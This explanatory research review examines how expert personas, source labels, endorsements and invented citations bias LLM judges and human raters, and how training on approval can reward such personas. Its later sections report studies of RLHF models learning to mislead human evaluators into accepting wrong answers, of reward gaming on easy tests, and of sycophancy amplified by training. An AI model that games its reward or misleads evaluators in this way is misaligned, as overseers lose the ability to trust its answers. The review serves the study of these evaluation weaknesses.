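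The onlookers may also have paid more attention to the source than ordinary readers do. Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who couldn't say whose advice they had read, and Beckmann and colleagues excluded 130 people for a similar mistake. People who never notice a label can't respond to it, so its average effect on a real website may be smaller. To learn about paid raters, an experimenter could keep such people in the analysis and give half the participants the raters' guidelines, while the rest read as they normally would.

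## Measuring how language-model judges respond to signs of expertise

LLM judges are easier to test than people. In the nurse experiment, different people rated the nurse's advice and the chatbot's, and anyone asked to rate the same advice twice would have remembered it. A language model keeps no memory between conversations, so an experimenter can show it the same answers again and change only the sign of expertise.

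Studies of LLM judges vary several different signs.

| Sign | Who makes the statement | Nosebleed example |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Someone else, about the author | [Answer written by a physician] |
| Endorsement | Someone else, about the answer | A physician thinks this answer is right. |
| Citation | The author, about a publication | Tilt your head back (*Handbook of Emergency Care*, p. 142). |
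| Claimed expertise | The author, in the first person | As a physician, I advise you to tilt your head back. |

Only the last of these is an expert persona speaking for itself, though a model playing a physician may well add citations too.

### The swap test

In a swap test, a judge reads two answers to the same question, one labelled as an expert's and the other as coming from an unknown source, and picks the better one. The experimenter then swaps the labels, without changing the answers or their order, and asks again. A judge that goes only by content picks the same answer both times. If the choice follows the expert label, the label determined the choice for that pair. A judge that always picks the first answer will do so under both labellings, so the test doesn't count that habit as an effect of the label.

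In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this test on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit threads asking for simple explanations. They asked GPT-4o to choose the better answer in each pair and give a short reason.

| Labels exchanged | First answer chosen when it had the first label | First answer chosen when it had the second label | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
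| Human expert / unknown source | 62 | 44 | 18 |
| Human / unknown source | 54 | 47 | 7 |
| Human / language model | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| Written in 2025 / written in 1950 | 72 | 42 | 30 |

When the first answer carried the expert label, GPT-4o chose it in 62 of 100 pairs. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first answer in 44 pairs and the second, now labelled as the expert's, in 56. Over both rounds it chose the expert-labelled answer 118 times out of 200, or 59%. A judge that ignored the labels would have chosen it exactly half the time.

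The shift of 18 is a net figure. Marioriyad and colleagues define their measure as the share of verdicts that change, but they report the difference between the two columns. That difference would be 18 if 18 verdicts moved towards the expert label and none moved away, but also if 30 moved towards it and 12 away, for a total of 42 changes. At least 18 of the 100 verdicts changed, but the published table doesn't show how many more did.

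With only 100 pairs, the smaller shifts are hard to interpret. A net shift of 7, for example, could mean that 12 verdicts moved towards the "human" label and 5 moved away from it. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven. The expert result is more reliable, because even a split of 30 to 12 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

GPT-4o never mentioned a label in its reasons, citing instead the winning answer's clarity, fluency or completeness. Similarly, the students in Hovland and Weiss's study considered an article's conclusion better justified when a trusted source had signed it. An auditor therefore won't detect a label's effect by reading the judge's explanations.

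Nobody had marked the ELI5 answers as right or wrong, so the experiment can't show that the labels led GPT-4o to worse choices. The experimenters attached the labels arbitrarily, but GPT-4o had no way to detect this. If the labels had been true, giving them some weight might have improved its choices.

As in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the published results have no unlabelled baseline, so some of the 18 points may reflect distrust of the "unknown source". They also include no comparison between an expert and a language model, which would matter most for a persona. Marioriyad and colleagues report the expert label only for GPT-4o on ELI5, although they also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and a set of short stories.

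A simpler way to rule out the effect of content is to have one model write both answers. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), the same language model wrote both summaries in each pair, but labels unrelated to expertise attributed them to different kinds of software. Compared with blind judging, the labels shifted 29% to 51% of verdicts to the favoured side, depending on the judge, and none to the other side.

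*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, covers six judges and more kinds of label. It found particularly strong effects for dates and for calling an author educated or uneducated. The judges again almost never mentioned source labels, in most cases 0% of the time and rarely above 2%. Dates were a partial exception, since Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its explanations on ELI5, but swapping the dates still shifted its verdicts by 32 points.

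In *Same Text, Different Filename*, the economist Popov (2026) had three judges, all old models by now, score the writing in four of Popov's own texts from 0 to 10. The judges were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each text came with one of six filenames, such as "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_ChatGPT", and each judge scored every combination of text and filename 152 times. The labels typically moved the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the direction depended on the judge. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored texts with a chatbot's name slightly higher than texts with a human name or none, while the other two scored them lower.

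The effects on individual texts were larger than the average effects. Gemini 4 Argon scored an exam answer 0.24 points higher under "Chen" than under "Sergey", but a book extract 0.35 points lower, and its average difference across all four texts was close to zero. The largest gap between two labels on the same text was 0.85 points, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Popov's labels name people and chatbots rather than experts, so the results show only that current judges still react to who supposedly wrote a text.

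The effect of a label also depends on how the judge receives it. When Popov included the filename in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the exam answer 3.56 without a name and 4.25 with Claude's name. When the judge opened an uploaded file instead, the scores were 4.77 and 4.49, so Claude's name slightly lowered the score. A swap test therefore has to present the label the way the real judging system would.

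### Endorsements from students and physicians

An endorsement can be informative because it comes from someone other than the author. If a second doctor has checked the nosebleed advice, there is more reason to trust it. The phrase "As a physician" doesn't add a second opinion, because it comes from the person who gave the answer.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They followed each question with a line saying that, for example, a first-year medical student or a board-certified physician thinks the answer is B. The endorsers had four levels of expertise and were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Without an endorsement, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% right on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

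| Endorser | Accuracy when the endorser is right | Accuracy when the endorser is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

With a physician's endorsement (bottom row), the model got nearly everything right when the physician was right, but did worse than random guessing when the physician was wrong. Wrong endorsements changed 61% of its answers, and the model also became more confident, spreading its probability less evenly over the options.

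The top row is harder to explain, because a student's correct endorsement lowered accuracy by almost 13 points. If the model were simply avoiding the student's choices, a wrong endorsement should have raised its accuracy, but it didn't. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, gained 18 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. Something other than trust must be affecting these scores, so comparisons with the no-endorsement baseline are unreliable. Comparisons between endorsers are more reliable because only the title changes. When the endorsement was wrong, replacing the first-year student with the physician lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 34 points.

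The scoring method may be partly responsible. Mammen and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters directly instead of letting the models write an answer. They conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but if the probabilities were read straight away, these models apparently had no chance to reason. They also tested no models with more than 32 billion parameters.

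The models were answering questions with a hint, not acting as judges. A model that gets 54% right has good reason to follow a physician, who would normally do better. The hint was misleading only because the experimenters deliberately gave the physician a wrong answer.

In one part of the study, the researchers wrote correct answers in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without naming either, and measured the difference between the model's internal activations for the two styles. When they subtracted that difference from its activations as it answered other questions, a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer misled it less. This suggests that the models represent an expert's way of writing and an expert's title in related ways. However, any large disturbance might make a model less responsive to hints, so subtracting an unrelated pattern of the same size would show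 whether the result is specific to expertise.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could check for itself whether a program had moved a database correctly. The judge verified that all 200 rows had arrived, but still failed the program after reading a false "expert" screening note. It gave the program a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note. This is a single illustrative case, and the judge rejected good work, which is the opposite of the error people usually worry about.

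*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that some judges scored incorrect math solutions slightly higher when they included appeals to expert authority. GPT-4o gave lower scores on five of six benchmarks when these appeals were included.

### Invented citations, in 2024 and 2026

The best-known test of authority bias uses fake references rather than titles or endorsements. It is part of CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases in LLM judges that Ye, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). They had GPT-4-Turbo invent a book, a web address or a quotation, attached it to one of two answers, and counted how often the judge's verdict stayed the same.

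With the citation added, the six judges kept between 66% (ChatGPT) and 87% (Claude 3.5) of their verdicts. But they also changed some verdicts when they saw the same pair again unchanged. ChatGPT repeated 91% of its verdicts on unchanged pairs, so the citation seems to have had a large effect on it. GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% with the citation and 85.6% on unchanged pairs, so the citation had almost no effect on it.

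Ye and colleagues describe authority as an open bias because the judge in their example wrote that it preferred the answer with a citation. Source labels, by contrast, affect verdicts without the judge mentioning them. But the percentage of unchanged verdicts doesn't show whether a citation made a judge more or less likely to prefer an answer.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff reran nine of the tests on two judges from the original study and five current ones. They also found that most of the invented citations in CALM's released data appear to belong to other questions. They generated new citations and added each one to the better answer as well as to the worse one. The better answer is the one preferred in the dataset the pair came from, which isn't always the more correct one.

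| Judge | Chose the better answer, no citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |

A citation made an answer more likely to be chosen when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, and less likely with all the other judges. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the cited answer in 6% of cases when it was the worse one and 27% when it was the better one. Overall, it chose the cited answer about one time in six, compared with the one in two expected if citations had no effect.

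Adding a citation to the worse answer raised the median accuracy of the five current judges from 67% to 89%, while adding it to the better answer lowered the median to 31%. Lukassen and colleagues rightly give the judges no credit for the rise, since the verdicts depended on the citation rather than the quality of the answers. An experimenter who put citations only on the worse answers would have wrongly concluded that the judges were hard to fool.

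GPT-4o, one of CALM's original judges, already avoided citations in this test, so the table may not show that judges have learned to distrust authority. GPT-4o may have avoided citations in 2024 as well, but the original measure could not have shown it.

Avoiding these citations isn't obviously a mistake, either. One cites an invented 1994 interview with Nelson Mandela to support the statement that a bird leaves its nest. A judge that marks an answer down for that is penalizing a real defect. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations could show whether current judges would also avoid genuine, relevant sources.

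They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict. These models also avoided answers with citations. In about a fifth to a quarter of cases where the worse answer had a citation, the typical model's probability moved by more than 10 points without changing the verdict. A swap test that counts only changed verdicts misses these shifts, which matter when a developer uses the probability as a score.

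### How close these tests come to a persona

None of these experiments compared two answers that differed only in a first-person claim such as "as a physician". The MT-Bench gains under long expert personas don't isolate the effect of such a claim either, because the persona changed the whole answer.

The source label in *The Silent Judge* comes closest to a persona's claim of expertise, since it identifies the author as an expert. But the person running the comparison gave GPT-4o that label, while a persona's claim appears in the answer being judged, so a judge has more reason to believe the label. The label also described the expert as human. CALM's instructions tell the judge that two AI assistants wrote the answers, which would make "as a physician" plainly false.

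Some evidence suggests that labels influence current judges less than they influenced GPT-4o. Lukassen and colleagues added a note, meant as a neutral control, that one of the assistants "identifies as" a software engineer. The note changed at most 2 in 100 verdicts by any of the five current judges, beyond the changes expected by chance. Most of the questions had nothing to do with software, so a matching profession might have a larger effect. In another test, they labelled the worse answer with the name of a strong current model and the better answer with the name of an old, weak one. This changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, although the instructions had told the judges not to favour particular names.

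The citation results are less direct but may be a useful warning. A model that writes "as a physician" has invented a credential, much as GPT-4-Turbo invented the Mandela interview. If current judges treat the two alike, claiming expertise would lower an answer's chances. Both this and the opposite prediction, based on GPT-4o and its expert label, are guesses, and neither is better supported. *Who Endorsed It?* is the least relevant here because its models answered questions instead of judging answers, and the physician was a third party.

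The missing experiment would take few resources. An experimenter could take pairs of answers to medical questions, add "As a physician" to the first answer, then move it to the second, and count how often a current judge model picks the answer with the claim. Comparing these results with a round in which neither answer has the claim would show whether it helps or hurts. Another round, with an empty opening such as "To answer your question" in place of the claim, would show whether any extra phrase has the same effect. The experimenter would run every round twice, once telling the judge that AI models wrote the answers and once saying nothing about who wrote them.

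## Testing whether a persona gets more wrong answers accepted

To test whether a persona leads a judge to accept more wrong answers, an experimenter needs answers already marked right or wrong against an answer key, each in one version with the persona and one without. Counting how often the judge picks the answer that says "as a physician" would show whether the claim makes an answer more likely to be picked, but not whether the judge accepts more mistakes.

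### Four kinds of answer

| | Without the persona | With the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Sit down, lean forward and pinch your nose for 10 to 15 minutes. | As a physician, I advise you to sit down, lean forward and pinch your nose for 10 to 15 minutes. |
| Wrong answer | Sit down, tilt your head back and wait until the bleeding stops. | As a physician, I advise you to sit down, tilt your head back and wait until the bleeding stops. |

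Raters see one answer at a time and accept or reject it, without knowing which answers are right. A person should see only one version of each answer, chosen at random, but an LLM judge can see both versions in separate conversations.

Raters have to judge right answers too, because verdicts on wrong answers alone can't separate a loss of discrimination from a gain in leniency.

The version without the persona can open with "First of all, I advise you to", which has as many words as the physician's opening but mentions no credential.

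Expert style is harder to add without changing the content. "Extend the neck" means the same as "tilt your head back", but "extend the neck to reduce venous pressure" adds a claim. One solution is to have someone who doesn't know the experiment's purpose list the claims in each version, and to discard any pair whose lists differ.

### Why new answers need a separate test

Rewriting a fixed answer shows how raters respond to the signs of expertise. But when a company adds a role prompt to its chatbot, the model writes new answers and makes different mistakes, so the false acceptance rate can rise even if raters ignore the persona.

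Suppose a model without a persona gives 100 wrong answers. Raters accept 10% of the 60 answers with obvious errors and 60% of the 40 with subtle ones, or 30 answers in total. Now suppose a role prompt prevents 40 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else. Raters then accept 26 of the remaining 60 wrong answers. The false acceptance rate has risen from 30% to 43%, although raters judge each answer as before and accept fewer wrong answers in total.

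The company should therefore generate new answers under both prompts and count how many wrong ones people accept. It also has to test rewritten answers to learn whether the persona itself misleads anyone.

### Separating discrimination from leniency

Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate a rater's discrimination from the rater's leniency. It assumes that each answer seems correct to the rater to some degree, and that the rater accepts any answer above a certain threshold. Right answers seem more correct on average, but the two groups overlap, so the rater accepts some wrong answers too.

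Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. Leniency, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means a lenient rater and a positive c a strict one. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models, gives the usual formulas:

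d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of right answers that the rater accepts, and F is the false acceptance rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose that, without the persona, raters accept 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Since z(80%) is 0.842 and z(30%) is −0.524, d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16.

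| | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 30% | 42% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Leniency (c) | −0.16 | −0.49 |

The persona has made the raters more lenient but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) describes this pattern in perception experiments, where a more lenient threshold raises both correct detections and false alarms.

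The effect on users depends on how many answers are wrong. If 700 of 1,000 answers are right, raters accept 560 right answers and 90 wrong ones when there is no persona, so 13.8% of the answers they accept are wrong. With the persona, they accept 616 right answers and 126 wrong ones, which raises the share to 17.0%.

Simpler measures of judgement conflict on the same data. The gap between H and F shrinks from 50 points to 46, which looks like worse judgement, but the share of correct verdicts on these 1,000 answers rises from 77% to 79%. If half of the answers were wrong, that share would instead fall from 75% to 73%.

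Greater leniency isn't always harmful, either. In this example the persona gets 56 more right answers and 36 more wrong ones accepted, so it does harm overall if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is probably true of the nosebleed, since somebody who rejects good advice can look for more but may end up with blood in the throat after accepting the bad advice.

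The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong answers are equally spread out. If they aren't, a change in leniency alone can look like a change in discrimination. The experimenter can check the assumption by asking for graded verdicts, such as "definitely correct" and "probably correct".

### How many wrong answers the test needs

To detect a rise in the false acceptance rate from F₁ to F₂, the approximate number of wrong answers in each condition is

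n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] ÷ (F₂ − F₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 30% to 42%, the result is 247, so the experiment needs about 250 wrong answers with the persona and 250 without. Detecting a rise half as large, from 30% to 36%, would take about 960 in each condition.

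The ratings must be independent. If each person rates ten wrong answers, some people will be lenient throughout, so the extra ratings add less information than ratings from new people would. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's verdicts, the experiment would need 475 ratings per condition instead of 250. Asking 50 people about the same five wrong answers wouldn't help much either, because the result might hold only for those five.

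The test needs fewer wrong answers if an LLM judge sees both versions of every answer. If the persona changes 16% of the judge's verdicts on wrong answers from rejection to acceptance and 4% from acceptance to rejection, the acceptance rate still rises by 12 points, and about 110 wrong answers are enough.

Showing that discrimination has stayed the same takes far more data. With 250 right and 250 wrong answers in each condition, the margin of error on the change in d′ is about ±0.35. In the invented example, the experimenter could be confident that raters had become more lenient, but couldn't rule out that they had lost a quarter of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

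### Plausible explanations and multimodal judges

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) applied this analysis to 14 models that can read both images and text. They varied explanations instead of personas, but their design is otherwise very close to the one described here.

Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The questions covered medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 180 of these questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. The judges saw each answer without an explanation, and again with an explanation of 80 to 100 words in its favour.

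The explanation could be a plain justification, the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had produced with its answer, or an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques. As controls, Cai and colleagues used explanations from other questions and generic text that would fit any image.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
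| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% | | |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| The model's reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic text | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of another question | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

As in the invented example, all three kinds of plausible explanation made the judges more lenient on average, and none clearly changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones. False acceptance rose by about 13 points, but anyone who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed this. Accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more right answers, which offset most of the additional mistakes.

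Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% when generic text was added.

The generic text resembles expert writing but has no content. It uses terms such as "cross-referencing" and "spatial arrangement" and had the highest reading level of all the explanations, yet it made judges slightly stricter. The persuasive arguments contained more rhetoric than the plain justifications but worked no better. Specific support for the answer seems to be what sways these judges. A persona that makes a model explain its answers at greater length could therefore get more wrong answers accepted, even if judges ignore the words "as a physician".

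Expert endorsement, one of the 41 techniques, raised acceptance of wrong answers by 13.9 points when the model writing the argument could see the image and by 11.6 when it couldn't, compared with 12.7 for a plain justification. Testimonials from non-experts raised it by 10.9 and 9.3 points. Citing an expert may work slightly better than citing a non-expert, but it seems to add almost nothing to a plain justification. The writing model also had to preserve the original reasoning, so the endorsements may have been weak.

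The effect varied widely between judges. False acceptance rose by about 20 points among the eight open models, which are fairly small. It rose by 4 to 13 points in four of the six closed models and fell in the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Cai and colleagues ran the closed models at their lowest reasoning settings, so a judge allowed to reason for longer might do better.

Many of the questions were hard for these judges, which accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. The judges themselves answered 93% of a separate set of easy questions correctly. When Cai and colleagues paired those easy questions with deliberately wrong answers, persuasive arguments still raised the share of wrong answers accepted, but only from about 16% to 23%. An experiment that tests personas with obvious, planted mistakes may therefore find a smaller effect than one that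 uses real mistakes.

Explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 14% of the scale when they were separate from the answer, and by 20% to 23% when the two were merged into a single text. Chatbots usually give the answer and explanation as one text, with or without a persona.

### When a show of diligence makes judges stricter

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same theory and found a change in the opposite direction. Five LLM judges with access to customer reviews checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Some recommendations included a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked each requirement, similar to how a persona might describe its professional care.

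When the reviews didn't say which restaurant they described, adding the detailed account cut acceptance of right recommendations from 61% to 40%. The judges caught nearly every wrong recommendation in either case. In terms of accepting answers, c rose from 0.94 to 1.59, so the judges became much stricter. (Chen and colleagues print these values with minus signs because they count rejection as the "yes" response.)

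Their estimate of d′ hardly changed, but it is less reliable than it looks. When judges accept no wrong answers, z(F) is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the count slightly to get a finite value. d′ then depends partly on that adjustment.

The judges again differed. The two Claude models were barely affected, while Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of right recommendations to 96% when the account also included a claim of a special re-check. Labelling each review with its restaurant made the judges less strict, but the three open models still rejected more right answers as the account grew more detailed.

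The two experiments' results may disagree because judges could check the answers more easily in one than in the other. Chen and colleagues always put the evidence against a wrong recommendation on the screen and warned the judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong. Judges in the multimodal experiment had to find the evidence in an image, and often couldn't. If so, an expert persona would be most dangerous on questions whose answers a judge can't verify, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

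### The nearest evidence on expert personas

No published study appears to have run all four conditions with an expert persona. Several come close, and each lacks something different.

In the closest experiment with people, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 265 physicians saw eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong. Half the physicians thought the advice came from an experienced radiologist, and the other half thought it came from an AI. They then made their own diagnoses, so the study recorded whether they followed wrong advice as well as what they thought of it.

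Radiologists rated the advice higher when it was labeled as coming from a human expert, but the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses or those of physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Wrong advice misled many physicians in both groups regardless of the label, and 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got the diagnosis wrong both times the advice was wrong.

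The study had no unlabeled advice for comparison, and it tested labels rather than claims made in the answer itself. It was also too small to detect a 12-point difference, because each of the two groups made only about 130 decisions on wrong advice under each label, roughly half the number needed.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used role prompts but let the models write new answers. In one prompt, they asked for complex language and technical terms, "as if you are an expert". In another, they asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic". Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked about 60 answers per prompt themselves.

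| Instruction to the model | Errors found by crowd workers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Expert, technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Very knowledgeable, authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Unfamiliar with the topic, cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Even if every answer the crowd workers marked really was wrong, they missed at least 79% of the wrong answers written without an instruction, 91% of those written under the authoritative prompt, and 76% of those written under the expert prompt. A confident tone may therefore make mistakes harder to notice than technical vocabulary does. But Hosking and colleagues found only 11 to 14 wrong answers under each of these three prompts, so the percentages are rough, and the mistakes differed from prompt to prompt. The workers had been told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, which makes the number of missed errors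 more worrying.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) included both right and wrong answers and controlled the wording more closely, but did not ask participants to accept or reject the answers. Instead, 205 people rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they trusted an AI's answers to exam questions. Each answer came with an explanation, and the explanations varied in tone, evidence, reasoning and layout. Participants trusted wrong answers most when the explanation resembled expert communication, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics.

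Fan and colleagues stress that participants trusted right and wrong answers almost equally (4.59 against 4.53), but that comparison includes only cases in which participants said they had relied on the explanation. Over all tasks, right answers scored 0.37 points higher, and the gap was 1.29 points when people relied on what they already knew. But in biology and medicine, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones (5.10 against 4.76). None of the explanations claimed a credential, and the ratings don't measure how many wrong answers people would have acted on.

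In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 300 participants rated medical answers that physicians had already sorted by accuracy. They found inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as real doctors' answers, and said they would often follow the inaccurate ones. They trusted an accurate AI answer more when told it came from a doctor. That increase is harmless, but it doesn't show how much a doctor's name increases trust in a wrong answer, which is the effect to measure in the experiment.

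The evidence on language models is less direct, apart from the expert endorsements in Cai and colleagues' study. Mammen and colleagues tested models that were answering questions, not rating answers, and Hwang and colleagues measured judges' scores rather than acceptance. In *Belief in Authority* (2026), one of several models evaluating together had the expert role, and the others shifted towards its opinion. That would matter to someone designing a panel of judges, but it doesn't show how a judge treats an answer whose author claims to be a physician.

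## Working out whether training on ratings rewards the persona

When a rater wrongly accepts an answer, the harm may stop with that rater unless a developer trains a model on the rater's verdicts. The model can then learn to write whatever won approval, which affects the answers its future users receive. Whether this training makes an expert persona more common depends on how much the persona increases approval and how much it reduces accuracy.

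### Less accurate and better liked

Take the invented raters from the signal-detection example and suppose that the persona lowers the model's accuracy from 70% to 66%.

| | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 66% |
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 42% |
| Average approval | 65.0% | 72.4% |

Average approval is the acceptance rate for each kind of answer, weighted by how common that kind is:

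No persona: 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 30% = 65.0%

Persona: 0.66 × 88% + 0.34 × 42% = 72.4%

The persona makes answers less accurate but raises their approval rate by about 7 percentage points, so training on approval makes the persona more common. In every 1,000 answers, raters accept 21 more right ones and 53 more wrong ones with the persona than without it. If the developer rewarded correctness instead, answers with the persona would score 4 points lower than answers without it.

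Answers given with the persona would keep their advantage in approval until their accuracy fell to 50%. To reach 72.4% approval without the persona, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 70% to almost 85%, which is much harder than adding "as a physician".

### The same effect in comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers rather than from acceptance. The standard formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a score and only the difference between the scores matters:

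P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a right answer scores 1.0 higher than a wrong one, and a persona adds 0.4 to either.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Lead of the right answer | Right answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 1.0 | 73% |
| Plain | Persona | 0.6 | 65% |
| Persona | Plain | 1.4 | 80% |
| Persona | Persona | 1.0 | 73% |

When both answers in a pair have the persona, the bonus raters give it cancels out. A reward model trained only on such pairs can't learn that raters like the persona, because the data has no comparisons between answers with it and answers without it. Similarly, if a role prompt makes a model write "as a physician" in every answer, the phrase can't help one of its answers beat another, so training on those comparisons creates no pressure to strengthen or remove the habit.

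If the persona raises the ratings of right and wrong answers equally, it also doesn't favor errors by itself. Right answers without the persona lose some comparisons they would otherwise have won against wrong answers that have it, but right answers with the persona win about as many extra comparisons against wrong answers without it. The highest-scoring answer is still a right one that has the persona. If the persona had no effect on accuracy, training could fill a model's answers with "as a physician" without making its mistakes more common.

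Errors become more common if the persona itself makes the model less accurate, as in the example. The persona's average score then exceeds the plain average by

bonus − lead × loss of accuracy = 0.4 − 1.0 × 0.04 = 0.36

Training favors the persona as long as this number is positive. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the lead is zero, and even a tiny bonus is enough for training to favor the persona. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar condition for answers that agree with the user, based on the difference in average reward between answers that agree and answers that don't, and the same reasoning applies to a persona.

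Checking whether raters agree may not reveal the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, which these checks don't remove. For example, five raters who all trust physicians will agree about an answer that claims to come from one.

### PRISM, a model that selects its own persona answers

PRISM, the training method in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, is a real example of using quality judgments to turn persona answers into training data. The model makes these judgments itself, without an answer key.

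The model first writes questions suited to each of 12 personas, such as a mathematician or a writer. It answers each question with and without the persona, then compares the two answers twice, reversing their order the second time. The persona's answer is selected only if it wins both comparisons. The researchers then train an adapter, a small add-on to the model, to reproduce the winning answers without the role prompt. The behavior no longer depends on a prompt, so users couldn't remove the persona by deleting one.

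The researchers added these double comparisons because Mistral-7B had overrated its mathematician answers when it scored answers one at a time. Swapping the order cancels a preference for whichever answer comes first. It doesn't cancel a preference for length or expert style, because an answer keeps those qualities in either position.

To limit the damage to accuracy, PRISM also trains a gate, a small classifier that switches the adapter on or off for each question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gate switched it on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, and accuracy stayed at the original 71.7%. With the adapter always on, accuracy fell to 67.4%. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the adapter barely reduced accuracy even without a gate.

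The gate can leave the persona off, but it doesn't check whether answers are correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, it learned from 600 examples to predict whether a persona's answer had won, with a final accuracy of 68.8%. If the model picks a wrong answer because it reads like a mathematician's, the gate learns to turn the persona on for similar questions. The gate may have protected MMLU scores partly because multiple-choice questions look so different from the open requests on which the persona tended to win.

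### A 2024 experiment on convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accepted wrong answers as correct before and after the models were trained. The models were small and are now old, but this is one of the few experiments that have tested the whole process on people.

Wen and colleagues had one model read long passages, choose between two answers to a question and argue for its choice. They trained it once with a general reward model based on users' preferences between chatbots, and once with a reward model based on ratings of similar arguments. A second model wrote programs and received a reward if they passed the two easiest tests.

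Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task. The 35 people who judged the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
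|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

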